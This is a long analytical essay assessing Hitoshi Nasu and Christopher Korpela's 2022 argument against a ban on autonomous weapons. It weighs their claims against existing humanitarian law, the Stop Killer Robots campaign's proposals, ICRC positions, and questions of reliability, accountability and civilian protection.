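# Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela's case against a ban on killer robots

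## The 2022 essay and the campaign it answers

*Stop the "Stop the Killer Robot" Debate*, a June 2022 essay by the law professor Hitoshi Nasu and the roboticist Colonel Christopher Korpela, argues against an international ban on autonomous weapons. Both men were then teaching at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the essay on its website. Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Nasu and Korpela were answering Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012 to seek a treaty against such weapons. After 13 years of UN talks, by Overton's count in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026), governments have still not agreed on binding rules.

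### The authors and the date

Nasu studies how the law of war applies to new technology, and he had written about nanotechnology and invisibility before he turned to artificial intelligence. He taught at the Australian National University and then at Exeter, according to his staff page, West Point's *Hitoshi Nasu*. In September 2021 he joined West Point, where he was to spend a good part of his time on robotics and AI projects with the engineers, as the Lieber Institute's *Announcement* (2021) explained. (The Lieber Institute is the academy's centre for the law of war.)

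Korpela directed West Point's Robotics Research Center. He has a doctorate in electrical engineering and had deployed twice to Iraq and once to Afghanistan. He also testified in 2017 and 2018 as a member of the US delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts, according to his biography on the International Committee of the Red Cross website. In that group, states' delegates discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The essay carries a note that its opinions are the authors' own and not the government's, but Korpela had already spoken for that government in the talks the essay discusses.

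The Council on Foreign Relations lists the essay under June 21, 2022. In it, Nasu and Korpela cite remarks that a Marine general made on May 25 and look ahead to the Group's July meeting, which ran from the 25th to the 29th (United Nations, 2022). The campaigners changed their demands over the years, so a fair test of the essay has to use their demands of mid-2022.

### The argument and the law behind it

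Nasu and Korpela make their case in three parts. Under "Existing Law" they contend that the law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably or that nobody can aim reliably at lawful targets, so a treaty against indiscriminate weapons would add nothing. They add that commanders and states remain answerable for the machines they choose to arm and send out. Under "Geopolitical Reality" they contend that the states investing most in the technology will not sign, so a ban would bind only states that keep their promises and leave them weaker against those that don't. Under "Humanitarian Benefits" they point to sensors that could break off an attack when civilians appear, and to small, accurate machines that could be used instead of high explosives. They give this last part the most weight, arguing that the worst thing about a ban is that it "will actually be inhumane".

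All of this rests on the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which sets the rules for how war may be fought. Three of its duties come up often in the debate.

- **Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. A drone crew may strike a tank. It may not strike the bus behind the tank that is taking villagers to market.
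- **Proportionality** rules out an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive against the military advantage expected. If the only way to kill one sniper is to bring down a block of flats full of families, the commander must not order the strike.
- **Precautions** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. A pilot with orders to bomb a barracks who sees on the approach that it is now a refugee shelter has to turn away.

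Nasu had covered much of this material nine months earlier in the Lieber Institute's *LAWS Debate at the United Nations* (2021), where "LAWS" means lethal autonomous weapons systems. He traced the requirements of distinction and precautions to both a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### What the Campaign asks for

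The Stop Killer Robots coalition formed in October 2012 and went public the next year. In October 2022, a few months after the essay, it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it had 190 member organisations in 67 countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2022). It now reports more than 300 (Stop Killer Robots, *About Us*). Human Rights Watch was a founding member and has written much of the coalition's legal argument.

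Speaking at the UN, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) initially asked states to ban "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that would target and attack without meaningful human control, before anyone had built them. By the time Nasu and Korpela wrote, the demand had more parts. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policy makers, begins with a wide definition that includes any weapon which, once activated, applies force to a target based on sensor data and without further human approval. Within that definition, the Campaign proposed to ban only systems that target people and systems that nobody can use with meaningful human control, for example because the user cannot limit where and for how long they operate, or cannot predict what will set them off. States could keep the rest, under rules to ensure that humans stay in control. *Crunch Time on Killer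 Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), has the same elements.

This scheme depends heavily on the distinction between people and objects. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022), published the month after the essay, addresses the difficulty that vehicles have people in them. A weapon that recognises people by their weight, heat or movement would be illegal, but one that recognises vehicles would not necessarily be, because its makers did not design its target profile to find people. Its users would still have to keep meaningful human control and obey existing law.

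The campaign's position has hardly changed since. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* keeps the two prohibitions and the rules for all other systems, and says that systems that target people would be banned "even when used with human control". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* urged the Group to add that ban to its draft text.

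### How fairly the essay describes its opponents

Compared with these demands, the essay presents the campaigners' doubts fairly but is wrong about what their treaty would cover. The error first appears in the standfirst, the summary line under the title, which gives the essay's target as "efforts to ban military use of artificial intelligence". The Campaign was not seeking such a broad ban. It had told the UN in 2017 that it did not want to prohibit autonomous systems in either military or civilian life. A few months before the essay appeared, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of banning autonomous weapons, wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that he was not talking about all military uses of AI and that some, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could do good.

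Editors often write standfirsts, so Nasu and Korpela may not have chosen those words. But their opening paragraph also shifts the subject from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. It begins with "military applications" of AI and then cites Michael Groen, the Marine general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to argue that AI's role in defence is more varied and less dramatic than supporters of a ban imagine. Groen's remarks, in C4ISRNET's *AI less about ‘killer robots,’ more about Pentagon transformation, Groen says*, were about data tools and learning from how businesses use AI. He called the reality "much more mundane" than talk of killer robots. A supporter of the Campaign's treaty could agree with all of this, because data tools do not select and attack people.

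In fairness to Nasu and Korpela, the campaigners themselves used the word "ban". Human Rights Watch's web page *Killer Robots* still called for a "preemptive ban" in 2024, more than two years after the organisation's own briefing paper had set out the mixed scheme. Only a later version of the page has "prohibit and restrict" instead. In November 2026 the menu above Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* still urged visitors to ask their politicians for "a global ban on killer robots". A reader who knew the Campaign from its slogans would have seen it roughly as Nasu and Korpela did. They also report Human Rights Watch's doubt about distinction and proportionality almost in its own words, and they call the campaigners' humanitarian concern "laudable".

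Still, a professor of weapons law and a former delegate to the talks could be expected to look past the slogans. Dakota Digital Review's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, which also opposes a ban, does this. It describes how campaigners moved from seeking a total ban, to a ban on offensive weapons only, to a requirement of meaningful human control. Nasu and Korpela's essay doesn't mention this shift, and the omission affects their argument. They point out that surface-to-air missiles can operate without a human in the loop and that nobody has outlawed them, but by the reasoning of the Campaign's advisory note, a missile that homes in on aircraft could stay in service. They warn that a ban would block sensors that call off an attack when civilians come into view, but the Campaign's treaty would allow such sensors on a weapon that hunts tanks under human control. The two sides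 do disagree about the "close combat capabilities" that Nasu and Korpela mention, because the Campaign wants to prohibit machines that use their own sensors to find and fight soldiers at close quarters.

Nasu and Korpela also leave out part of the moral objection. They present critics as complaining that machines cannot make complex ethical choices, and reply that missiles cannot make them either. Some campaigners do make that complaint, but the Campaign's case against targeting people is mainly about dignity: a system that senses, sorts and attacks people turns them into data, even if it picks the right person every time. The comparison with missiles that shoot down aircraft doesn't answer that objection.

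Nasu and Korpela write that a treaty would add nothing to existing law if it is "simply concerned about indiscriminate or egregious use". But at the 2022 talks the Campaign agreed with Ireland that prohibiting what the law already prohibits would not be enough, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 8*, a newsletter on the negotiations, recorded. So Nasu and Korpela's claim may well be true without applying to the proposal under discussion.

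Nasu's own position was closer to the Campaign's rules on the design of permitted systems than the essay suggests. In his 2021 post for the Lieber Institute, he proposed that the Group turn technical parameters into legal requirements, including a duty to build in safeguards that would disarm or divert a weapon if its target turned out to be protected. He thought states might agree on this, and he compared it to the existing rule that certain landmines must destroy or deactivate themselves. Unlike the campaigners, he thought it premature and unnecessary to discuss a new binding treaty before researchers had worked out what the parameters should be.

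### Why they wrote it

Nasu and Korpela explained themselves in an episode of the podcast Inside West Point, *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield* (2023). It came out in August, but Korpela talks as if it were still 2022, so they probably recorded it much closer to the essay's publication. The host, West Point's dean, believed that attempts to ban new weapons always fail, and he asked why they bothered to argue with the people making the attempt.

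Nasu's answer was "It's the public support we need, sir." Governments that can ignore their people will build what they like, he said, whereas the United States depends on voters and on the engineers and scientists who would have to do the work. He worried that the mainstream media was giving the public a one-sided view, full of machines running out of control. His example was a protest by Microsoft employees against supplying the Department of Defense with HoloLens augmented-reality goggles. He saw no ethical problem with the goggles and thought the protest had hurt the defence industry as a whole.

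That example may explain the essay's broad scope. Goggles are not an autonomous weapon, and no version of the Campaign's treaty would cover them. Nasu feared a broader reluctance to work on any military AI, so the treaty's exact terms mattered less to him than the mood around it. He had some reason to worry. Russell counted 30,000 signatures on his petition and millions of viewers for a short film he had originated. The Campaign's 2021 guide cites Ipsos surveys from 2019 and 2020 in which more than three in five people opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and it reports that hundreds of technology companies had pledged to stay out of the field.

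Nasu had already complained about speculation in *'Killer robots' are a reality in future battlefields* (2015), where he objected to a debate framed by Hollywood. In the podcast he supported the complaint with a precedent. Critics of armed drones, he said, once predicted that remote pilots would not feel what a soldier feels when killing someone face to face, and later research found that they do. The precedent is an odd choice because it gives little reassurance about autonomous weapons, which remove the person who has those feelings from the decision to kill.

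Korpela conceded more when asked whether the Campaign had any valid concerns. He allowed that algorithms can go wrong, that swarms are a worry, and that a mass-casualty event is possible. His remedy was constant testing and verification. He also said that nobody he worked with intended to let a machine decide whom to engage. He gave the example of a robot that stands beside a soldier at a checkpoint and works through the early, non-lethal steps of the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when and how its troops may use force). This robot might have no authority to kill, and the Campaign would have little reason to prohibit it.

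No critic of autonomous weapons seems to have answered the essay by name. The dean had read it and agreed with it, likening the Campaign to the movement before the Second World War to keep aeroplanes out of combat. *Balancing the lopsided debate*, by two other lawyers, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja, shares Nasu and Korpela's complaint that the Group has given the possible benefits of autonomy too little attention. The closest to a rebuttal is *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on a similar defence of autonomous weapons by another lawyer, Kevin Jon Heller. It predicts that war fought by humans and machines working together will become less humane, and it faults Heller for treating the question mostly as an exercise in legal abstraction. Nasu and Korpela's main points have since appeared in official policy. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026)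 reports that in November 2026 the United States told the other parties to the weapons convention, in a paper, that existing law suffices and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians. Nothing indicates that the officials who drafted the paper took the case from the essay.

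## Does existing law already forbid what a ban would forbid?

Existing law forbids only part of what a ban would forbid. It forbids autonomous weapons that nobody can aim, and Nasu and Korpela are right that a treaty restating that rule would change little. But the law does not clearly forbid a fairly accurate machine that finds and attacks soldiers by itself, and it does not specify how accurate such a machine would have to be. Supporters of a treaty want new rules on both points.

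### Weapons that nobody can aim

Both sides of the debate accept that customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. In their Council on Foreign Relations essay, Nasu and Korpela base their claim about unpredictable and unreliable weapons on this rule. They add that using such a weapon is a war crime if the user knows that nobody can reliably direct it at lawful targets.

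The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, interprets the rule broadly. It argues in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. It also thinks the rule probably covers weapons that keep learning after launch.

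Other lawyers are less sure. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held in November 2022 for 27 legal experts, including Nasu. The experts broadly agreed that a machine that attacks everything that moves would be illegal. At least a handful thought any weapon that changes its own parameters in the field would be illegal too, but a few replied that self-learning could make a weapon more reliable if testing and review came first. The United States has argued that a commander may activate a weapon without knowing which targets it will find, as long as the weapon keeps to a set type of target and a set area.

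The essay is too quick to treat unpredictability as already outlawed. Existing law prohibits weapons that nobody can aim, but lawyers have not settled how much unpredictability makes a weapon impossible to aim.

Nasu and Korpela also point out that the law prohibits machines designed to exterminate people of a particular race, gender or nationality. Such a massacre would be illegal with any weapon. A harder case is a weapon that, because of its training data, mistakes men of one ethnic group for fighters more often than other men, though nobody designed it to. Nasu had listed algorithmic bias among the technical challenges in his September 2021 post for the Lieber Institute. A rule against machines designed for extermination doesn't cover unintended bias, so lawyers would have to ask whether the weapon was accurate enough.

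### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Nasu and Korpela also appeal to consistency, noting that no treaty bans surface-to-air missiles or loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area until they find a target, then dive on it), although both can strike without anyone approving the individual attack. This shows that autonomy is not illegal in itself, but the ICRC doesn't claim that it is.

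But the comparison is a poor guide to the weapons in dispute. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use today's autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and an operator who can intervene is nearly always watching. A warship will still be a warship when the missile arrives, but a soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds, and a civilian truck that carried troops in the morning may carry a fleeing family in the afternoon.

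Nasu and Korpela leave out contact mines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they sense a person or a vehicle and explode without any further human decision. The general duty to spare civilians already applied to mines, but states did not think it was enough. They agreed a protocol on mines in 1980 and a stricter one in 1996. In 1997 a large majority banned mines that a person sets off but left anti-vehicle mines legal.

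A defender of the essay could fairly answer that a mine can't see its target and may lie in the ground for decades, whereas a drone has a camera and a battery that runs out. But the example is still evidence against the idea that general rules are enough. So is the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which exempts certain weapons only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to find and engage a single target object. States had to negotiate the number ten because nobody could have worked it out from the principle of distinction.

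### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

In the essay's last legal argument, Nasu and Korpela deny that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, in which nobody can be held responsible for an unlawful killing. They argue that autonomy alone harms nobody because the payload does the damage, and that the state remains accountable because people decide whether to arm a machine, with what, and where to send it.

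The main opposing case is *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. According to Harvard Law School's summary, the report concluded that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape criminal and civil liability, which would leave future crimes undeterred and victims without retribution. A commander's liability would be hard to prove because a prosecutor would have to show that he meant the weapon to kill civilians, or at least could have foreseen that it would, and Human Rights Watch is worried about killings that nobody foresaw.

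Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, updated this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Engineers can claim they could not anticipate what a deep-learning system would do in combat. Command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for crimes they should have prevented, requires control over human subordinates. Victims who sue for damages face state immunity and classified evidence. Later in the post, however, Mako relies on command responsibility to help close the accountability gap without a new treaty. A commander who deploys a weapon that he knows, or should know, has serious defects could be guilty of a war crime.

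The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Nasu and Korpela's conclusion is about states, which may owe compensation for what their forces do, while Human Rights Watch is asking which individuals can be imprisoned. Nasu's earlier statement that commanders are "always accountable" for the weapons they use, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), comes closer to meeting that concern, but a commander can be accountable for a weapon without being guilty of a crime. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an accident is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the malfunction and the attacker took due care, but how much care is due remains unclear.

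The same is true of a guided bomb with a faulty fin, so autonomous weapons did not create this gap. They could widen it if they fail more often in ways nobody foresees. A ban would narrow it for the weapons it covered. If states wrote the ban into their criminal law, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the commander knowingly used a forbidden weapon, not what he expected it to do.

### Dignity and the Martens clause

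Human Rights Watch would object even to a machine that never hit the wrong person, and it cites the Martens clause in support. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the clause in 1899 to break a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference over the powers of occupying armies. In its modern form, in Additional Protocol I, the clause protects civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers, through principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

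In its 2018 report *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would violate both of those standards. It said that treating people humanely requires compassion and an understanding of the value of life, which machines lack. Its evidence of public conscience included a 2013 survey in which 55 per cent of Americans, and 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel, opposed the trend towards such weapons.

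Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. Some read it as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties are silent. Others think it sets a standard of its own, so that a weapon contrary to humanity is illegal for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, treating the clause as a guide to interpreting doubtful rules. Human Rights Watch sets out all three readings and insists that states must at least take humanity and public conscience into account.

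None of these readings supports the claim that a treaty would add nothing. If the Martens clause has no force of its own, existing law permits a machine that accurately kills soldiers, and a treaty against such machines would add a great deal. If the clause does forbid them, a treaty would settle a question that lawyers have disputed for more than a century. The ban on blinding laser weapons is a precedent. Critics called the weapons inhumane and abhorrent to the conscience of humanity, and states banned them by treaty in 1995 without first settling what the clause required.

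Nasu had answered the dignity argument in his June 2021 post for the Lieber Institute, which concerned a Turkish attack drone. He wrote that armies have always looked for ways to kill from farther away, and that distance had already made it hard to respect the dignity of each individual target. He asked why a machine that picks out lawful targets is less humane than long-range artillery, which hits people en masse and does more incidental harm. In his view, the law already balances humanity against military necessity, and anyone who wants more than that has to explain what they mean by humanity.

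The comparison with artillery works well against the complaint about compassion, since a gun crew firing at a map reference can hardly pity people it can't see. It works less well against the Campaign's complaint that autonomous weapons turn people into data, or into "zeros and ones", as Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, put it. An officer who orders a barrage has at least decided to attack particular troops at a particular place and time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has approved a description, and a sensor later finds somebody who fits it. Perhaps that difference shouldn't matter much, since soldiers under shellfire have little reason to feel respected either, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

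Nasu also assumes, in brackets, that the machine is accurate and able to comply with the law.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

The whole legal argument depends on that assumption, and three months later, in a September 2021 piece for the Lieber Institute, Nasu himself explained why it is hard to state precisely. He wrote that the law has traditionally judged target identification by what the attacker believed. A machine has no beliefs and turns sensor data into probabilities, so lawyers need a measurable standard. Nasu asked what degree of reliability would make an attack lawful, and he called for "foundational research" to find out. Bruun and colleagues confirm that the law sets no maximum failure rate and no accuracy threshold for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

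A single figure would be hard to write down. Suppose, for example, that a weapon recognises 99 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks.

| Where it operates | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks it attacks | Civilian vehicles it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Busy road | 10 | 1,000 | about 10 | about 10 |

The weapon is the same in both places, but on the road half its victims are civilians. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, makes a similar point in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024). A rifle that never jams in the laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. A missile that dependably homes in on the strongest radio signal will just as dependably destroy a civilian radar if someone fires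 it near one.

The essay presents doubts about distinction and proportionality as "technological challenges" that need technological solutions, which is only partly right. Engineers can measure how often the weapon errs on the busy road, but they cannot tell a commander whether one civilian vehicle per tank is lawful, because that depends on someone deciding how much risk is acceptable.

In the essay's defence, the law of armed conflict already relies on standards that set no numerical threshold. No rule fixes how many civilian deaths make an attack "excessive", and armies manage with legal advisers and judgement. They could do the same here, chiefly through the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. But Bruun and colleagues note that this requirement is not customary law, so it does not bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States. Many states still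 consider reviews good practice, but even careful reviewers could disagree about the same weapon.

Nasu worried mainly that states would set too high a standard for autonomous weapons. Canada appeared to want a "high degree" of reliability. He argued that holding autonomous weapons to a strict test that older weapons did not have to meet would be a double standard, and he cited Finland's warning that armies might then keep using older weapons that are worse at telling targets apart. This objection is serious where the realistic alternative is unguided shelling, but weaker where it is a guided weapon with a person watching the target. Nasu's own reasoning also partly supports the other side. He says machines identify targets so differently from people that the traditional standard cannot apply to them, which means they need a separate one. He can still insist that the new standard be no stricter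 than the traditional one, but he would have to show how to compare the two.

### One drone, two verdicts

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood's fullest defence of autonomous weapons, Wood (2026) argues that distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A person who fires a shell must aim at a lawful target, but the shell itself doesn't have to be able to tell a soldier from a civilian.

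Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, with between five and ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, whom it identifies by their uniforms, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that these mistakes don't break the rule of distinction, because the commander would be aiming either weapon at the command centre, and the drone is not an agent that could itself attack anyone. He concludes that the duty of precautions would normally oblige the commander to use the drone, since it kills fewer civilians than the bomb.

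Given those numbers, it is hard to prefer the bomb. But Wood assumes the commander knows the error rate in advance, which a real commander may not. He also confines the drone to a building that is already a lawful target, and the argument would be much harder to make if the drone operated over a whole district.

It also depends on counting the operation as one attack on one building. In the ICRC's view, each time the system selects and engages a particular person or object, that is a separate attack, and the user must make sure it is lawful before switching the weapon on. The drone that shoots the cleaner has then attacked a civilian, and a commander who expected it to do so is in legal trouble. The ICRC thinks the duty of precautions can also count against using the drone, because if another weapon would let a human step in and reduce civilian harm, the commander may have to choose that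 one instead. Bruun and colleagues' experts split along similar lines over whether a "specific military objective" can be a whole class of targets. Everyone agrees that existing law applies to Wood's drone, but lawyers who know that law well can reach opposite verdicts.

### What a treaty could add

The ICRC wants states to choose between such readings by treaty. It concedes much to Nasu and Korpela, since it derives its proposals largely from existing law and thinks a rigorous legal review should already impose many of them. But it maintains that existing law "does not hold all the answers" and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. Its proposed treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where there are no civilians. The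 treaty would also limit their operating time, area and number of strikes, and require a human supervisor able to intervene wherever feasible.

These rules would largely avoid the need to find the right error rate. They would bar the tank-hunting weapon from the busy road however well it performed in tests. But they would also rule out Wood's drone, even where the commander's lawful alternative was the bomb.

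On a narrow reading of the essay, Nasu's positions of 2021 and 2022 are consistent. A treaty that repeated the existing prohibition would add nothing unless it also answered his question about reliability. But in 2021 he called it "premature (and unnecessary)" to discuss a treaty before the research was done, and the two words are hard to reconcile. If the discussion is premature, a treaty may still prove necessary once the research is done, so nobody can yet know that it is unnecessary. The essay, nine months later, no longer mentions the research.

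## Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Autonomous weapons could spare civilians in some attacks, but public evidence does not show that they would do so where civilians are most at risk. In their Council on Foreign Relations essay, Nasu and Korpela base their humanitarian argument on three mechanisms. They give no test results or casualty figures, so readers have to judge the mechanisms from Nasu's other writing and engineers' later measurements.

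### Three ways to do less harm

Autonomous weapons could spare civilians in three ways. First, they could verify the target again during the approach. Sensors on the weapon send images, drones in a swarm share what they detect, and software checks whether the object matches the target. Second, the weapon could break off its attack if civilians appear or the match fails. These two abilities would help an attacker carry out the duties to verify targets and to suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Third, a drone that flies right up to its target can strike more accurately, so it needs less explosive than a shell that lands somewhere near it.

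Nasu explained most fully how a weapon could verify its target and suspend an attack in the Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022), about a system from Halcon, a company in the United Arab Emirates. As he understood it, a human operator selects the target, such as an armoured vehicle, and the swarm calculates how many drones are needed to destroy it. The drones' cameras could confirm the target when no other surveillance is available. If something is wrong, a drone could go back to circling, whereas a laser-guided bomb has to land somewhere. Nasu thought the ethical case would be stronger still if the drones could correct human errors. If the coordinates were wrong, a bomb would hit whatever was there, but a drone sent to destroy a tank could call off the attack if its cameras showed a bakery. He left open whether Halcon had programmed its drones to do this.

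This is a good argument for letting software call off attacks, but a weaker one for letting it choose targets. If the software wrongly calls off an attack that a person ordered, the army loses a target, and if it fails to notice a civilian, the civilian is no worse off than with an ordinary missile. But software that also chooses the target can start attacks that no person would have ordered, and Nasu and Korpela don't separate the two cases.

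Sharing images within a swarm may also help less than Nasu and Korpela suggest. Three drones filming from different angles can show that the shape behind a wall is a tractor. But if they all run the same software, and it has learned to treat any man with a rifle as a soldier, all three will make the same mistake. The ICRC adds that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody designed, so a commander could predict only the probabilities of their effects.

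Smaller charges have a clearer benefit. Korpela predicted on Inside West Point that within 20 years it might be a war crime to fire a traditional artillery round, because nobody can call it back. A small drone would probably kill fewer bystanders than a shell. But its smaller charge wouldn't protect a civilian whom the software had mistaken for the target, and a human-piloted drone can carry the same charge.

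### The Kargu-2 and the armed farmer

In his June 2021 post for the Lieber Institute, Nasu had already examined the Kargu-2, a weapon that does choose its own human targets. The Turkish company STM built this small quadcopter to attack people. It can recognise them with machine learning and explodes close to them. A UN panel had reported that the Kargu-2 may have been used in Libya in a mode that needed no data link to an operator, though the panel did not say for certain that it had killed anyone unsupervised.

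Nasu thought image recognition could help meet the legal requirement to distinguish fighters from civilians if developers trained it on uniforms and other signs of membership in an armed force. But in civil wars, fighters often wear civilian clothes. A civilian who joins the fighting becomes a lawful target only for as long as he takes part, and a camera may not show when he starts or stops. Weapon detectors could help, but Nasu warned that they might fail to separate fighters from farmers holding rifles to defend their land. Tracking behaviour, such as mobile phone use, had not produced the desired results.

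A month later, Nasu suggested in *The Alpagu Autonomous Attack Drone* programming a similar weapon to attack only high-priority targets, such as people who are firing. That would protect the farmer who carries a rifle, but perhaps not one who shoots at looters.

Nasu's main solution was to choose where the weapon is used. If commanders send the drone only where they expect no civilians, and take every feasible precaution to keep it that way, they avoid almost the whole problem of telling civilians from fighters. This is sensible legal advice, but it removes most of the humanitarian benefit, because a howitzer wouldn't harm civilians in such a place either. An autonomous weapon can spare more civilians than older weapons only where some are present, and his solution doesn't work there. The main exception is when a shepherd wanders into an area the commander believed was empty, because a weapon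 with a camera might spare him and a shell would not.

### Machine errors and human errors

The mix of people in an area matters as much here as the mix of vehicles did for the tank-hunting weapon. Suppose a classifier (software that sorts people into fighters and civilians) flags 90 per cent of the fighters it detects and 10 per cent of the civilians as fighters. The table also includes two imaginary groups of soldiers, one that flags 20 per cent of civilians and one that flags 2 per cent.

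| Who is looking, and where | Fighters present | Civilians present | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine at the front line | 990 | 10 | 891 | 1 |
| Machine in a town | 100 | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Frightened soldiers in the town | 100 | 900 | 90 | 180 |
| Calm soldiers in the town | 100 | 900 | 90 | 18 |

At the front line, even this mediocre classifier flags only one civilian for every 891 fighters, which supports Nasu's view that restricting where the weapons are used can make up for the technology's limits. In the town, half the people it flags are civilians. A critic could add that even if the share of civilians flagged fell tenfold, to 1 per cent, the classifier would still flag nine civilians in the town.

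The critic's figures don't settle whether the machine should be used, because that also depends on how well people would do the same job. The machine flags half as many civilians as the frightened soldiers do, but five times as many as the calm ones. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, cite work by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller suggesting that the debate tends to play down human limitations. That complaint is fair, but the right comparison may sometimes be with a drone pilot watching the same video from a safe distance rather than a soldier in danger.

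Real error rates would also be harder to determine than the invented ones. In his Alpagu piece, Nasu distinguished systematic errors, which come from a weapon's design or its surroundings, from random ones. Developers can correct systematic errors or restrict the weapon's use to avoid them, but random errors are harder to control. He also wrote that field testing alone does not produce good enough data to make a weapon reliable in the field. A commander in the town would therefore be unsure which row of the table applied, and the law has not settled how much reliability is enough.

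### Surrender and safeguards

Keeping the weapon away from civilians does not protect soldiers who have stopped fighting. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of wounds, sickness or surrender. According to the UN panel, drones in Libya hunted down retreating forces. Nasu doubted that image processing could recognise someone who was unconscious or had internal injuries. He warned that knowingly using a weapon that can't spare such people may amount to an order to take no prisoners, which is illegal.

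A machine might detect that a fighter has dropped his rifle, but in his September 2021 post for the Lieber Institute, Nasu pointed out that the fighter could drop it when the drone arrived and pick it up when the drone left. The law on perfidy, which covers feigned surrender, generally wouldn't forbid this trick, because it applies only if the betrayal leads to a person's death, injury or, for some states, capture. A wounded man may also be unable to let go of his weapon.

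Nasu proposed a universally recognised surrender protocol that machines could detect, together with some way of taking the person out of action. Every conscript and insurgent who might face such a weapon would have to know the protocol. The ICRC notes that states don't even agree on the white flag, which some treat as surrender and others as a request to talk. It also thinks a soldier laying down his weapon to surrender and one preparing to shoulder it could look similar to a sensor. The ICRC quotes Nasu's warning about taking no prisoners, but concludes that autonomous weapons that target people should be banned, whereas he wanted to find out how to build them lawfully.

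Nasu's proposed safeguards for protected targets could include self-destruction, and they could also activate if unexpected civilians raised the likely harm above a preset threshold. He was less sure what should happen after a miss. The drone could keep searching within its original limits or become harmless, as some torpedoes do at the end of their run. The choice matters to people living nearby because a drone that keeps searching may attack someone its user never had in mind.

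The ICRC holds that such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty of precautions. The user must still take other feasible steps, such as gathering fresh information and warning residents. A threshold set at launch can also go out of date. Ten civilian deaths from an attack on a bridge might be proportionate while an armoured column is crossing it, but excessive an hour later when the column has gone.

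### Turning rules of engagement into software

Nasu and Korpela were working on a way to build limits into the machine from the start. Nasu said on Inside West Point that the idea came from one of their informal conversations. Soldiers already follow rules of engagement, so perhaps engineers could write something similar for a machine. He wanted to set technical parameters that would keep its autonomous functions within legal and policy limits, rather than load legal textbooks into it.

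The podcast's host, West Point's dean, doubted that a machine could distinguish civilians from lawful targets when soldiers themselves struggle to tell which civilians are taking part in the fighting. Korpela believed it could, but his example was a robot that stands beside a soldier at a checkpoint and might have no authority to kill. He said the robot could take more risk than the soldier. He agreed with the dean that it would have no emotions to distort its response, and added that it would not feel fear or fatigue.

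The checkpoint case is the most convincing humanitarian example either man gives. A driver who doesn't stop at a checkpoint may be a bomber, or he may have bad brakes. A soldier who waits to find out risks his life, but a robot can wait because the army can replace it. Because this benefit comes from the robot being replaceable, the army would lose none of it by forbidding the robot to kill. The example therefore supports using robots in war but does little to support letting them choose whom to kill.

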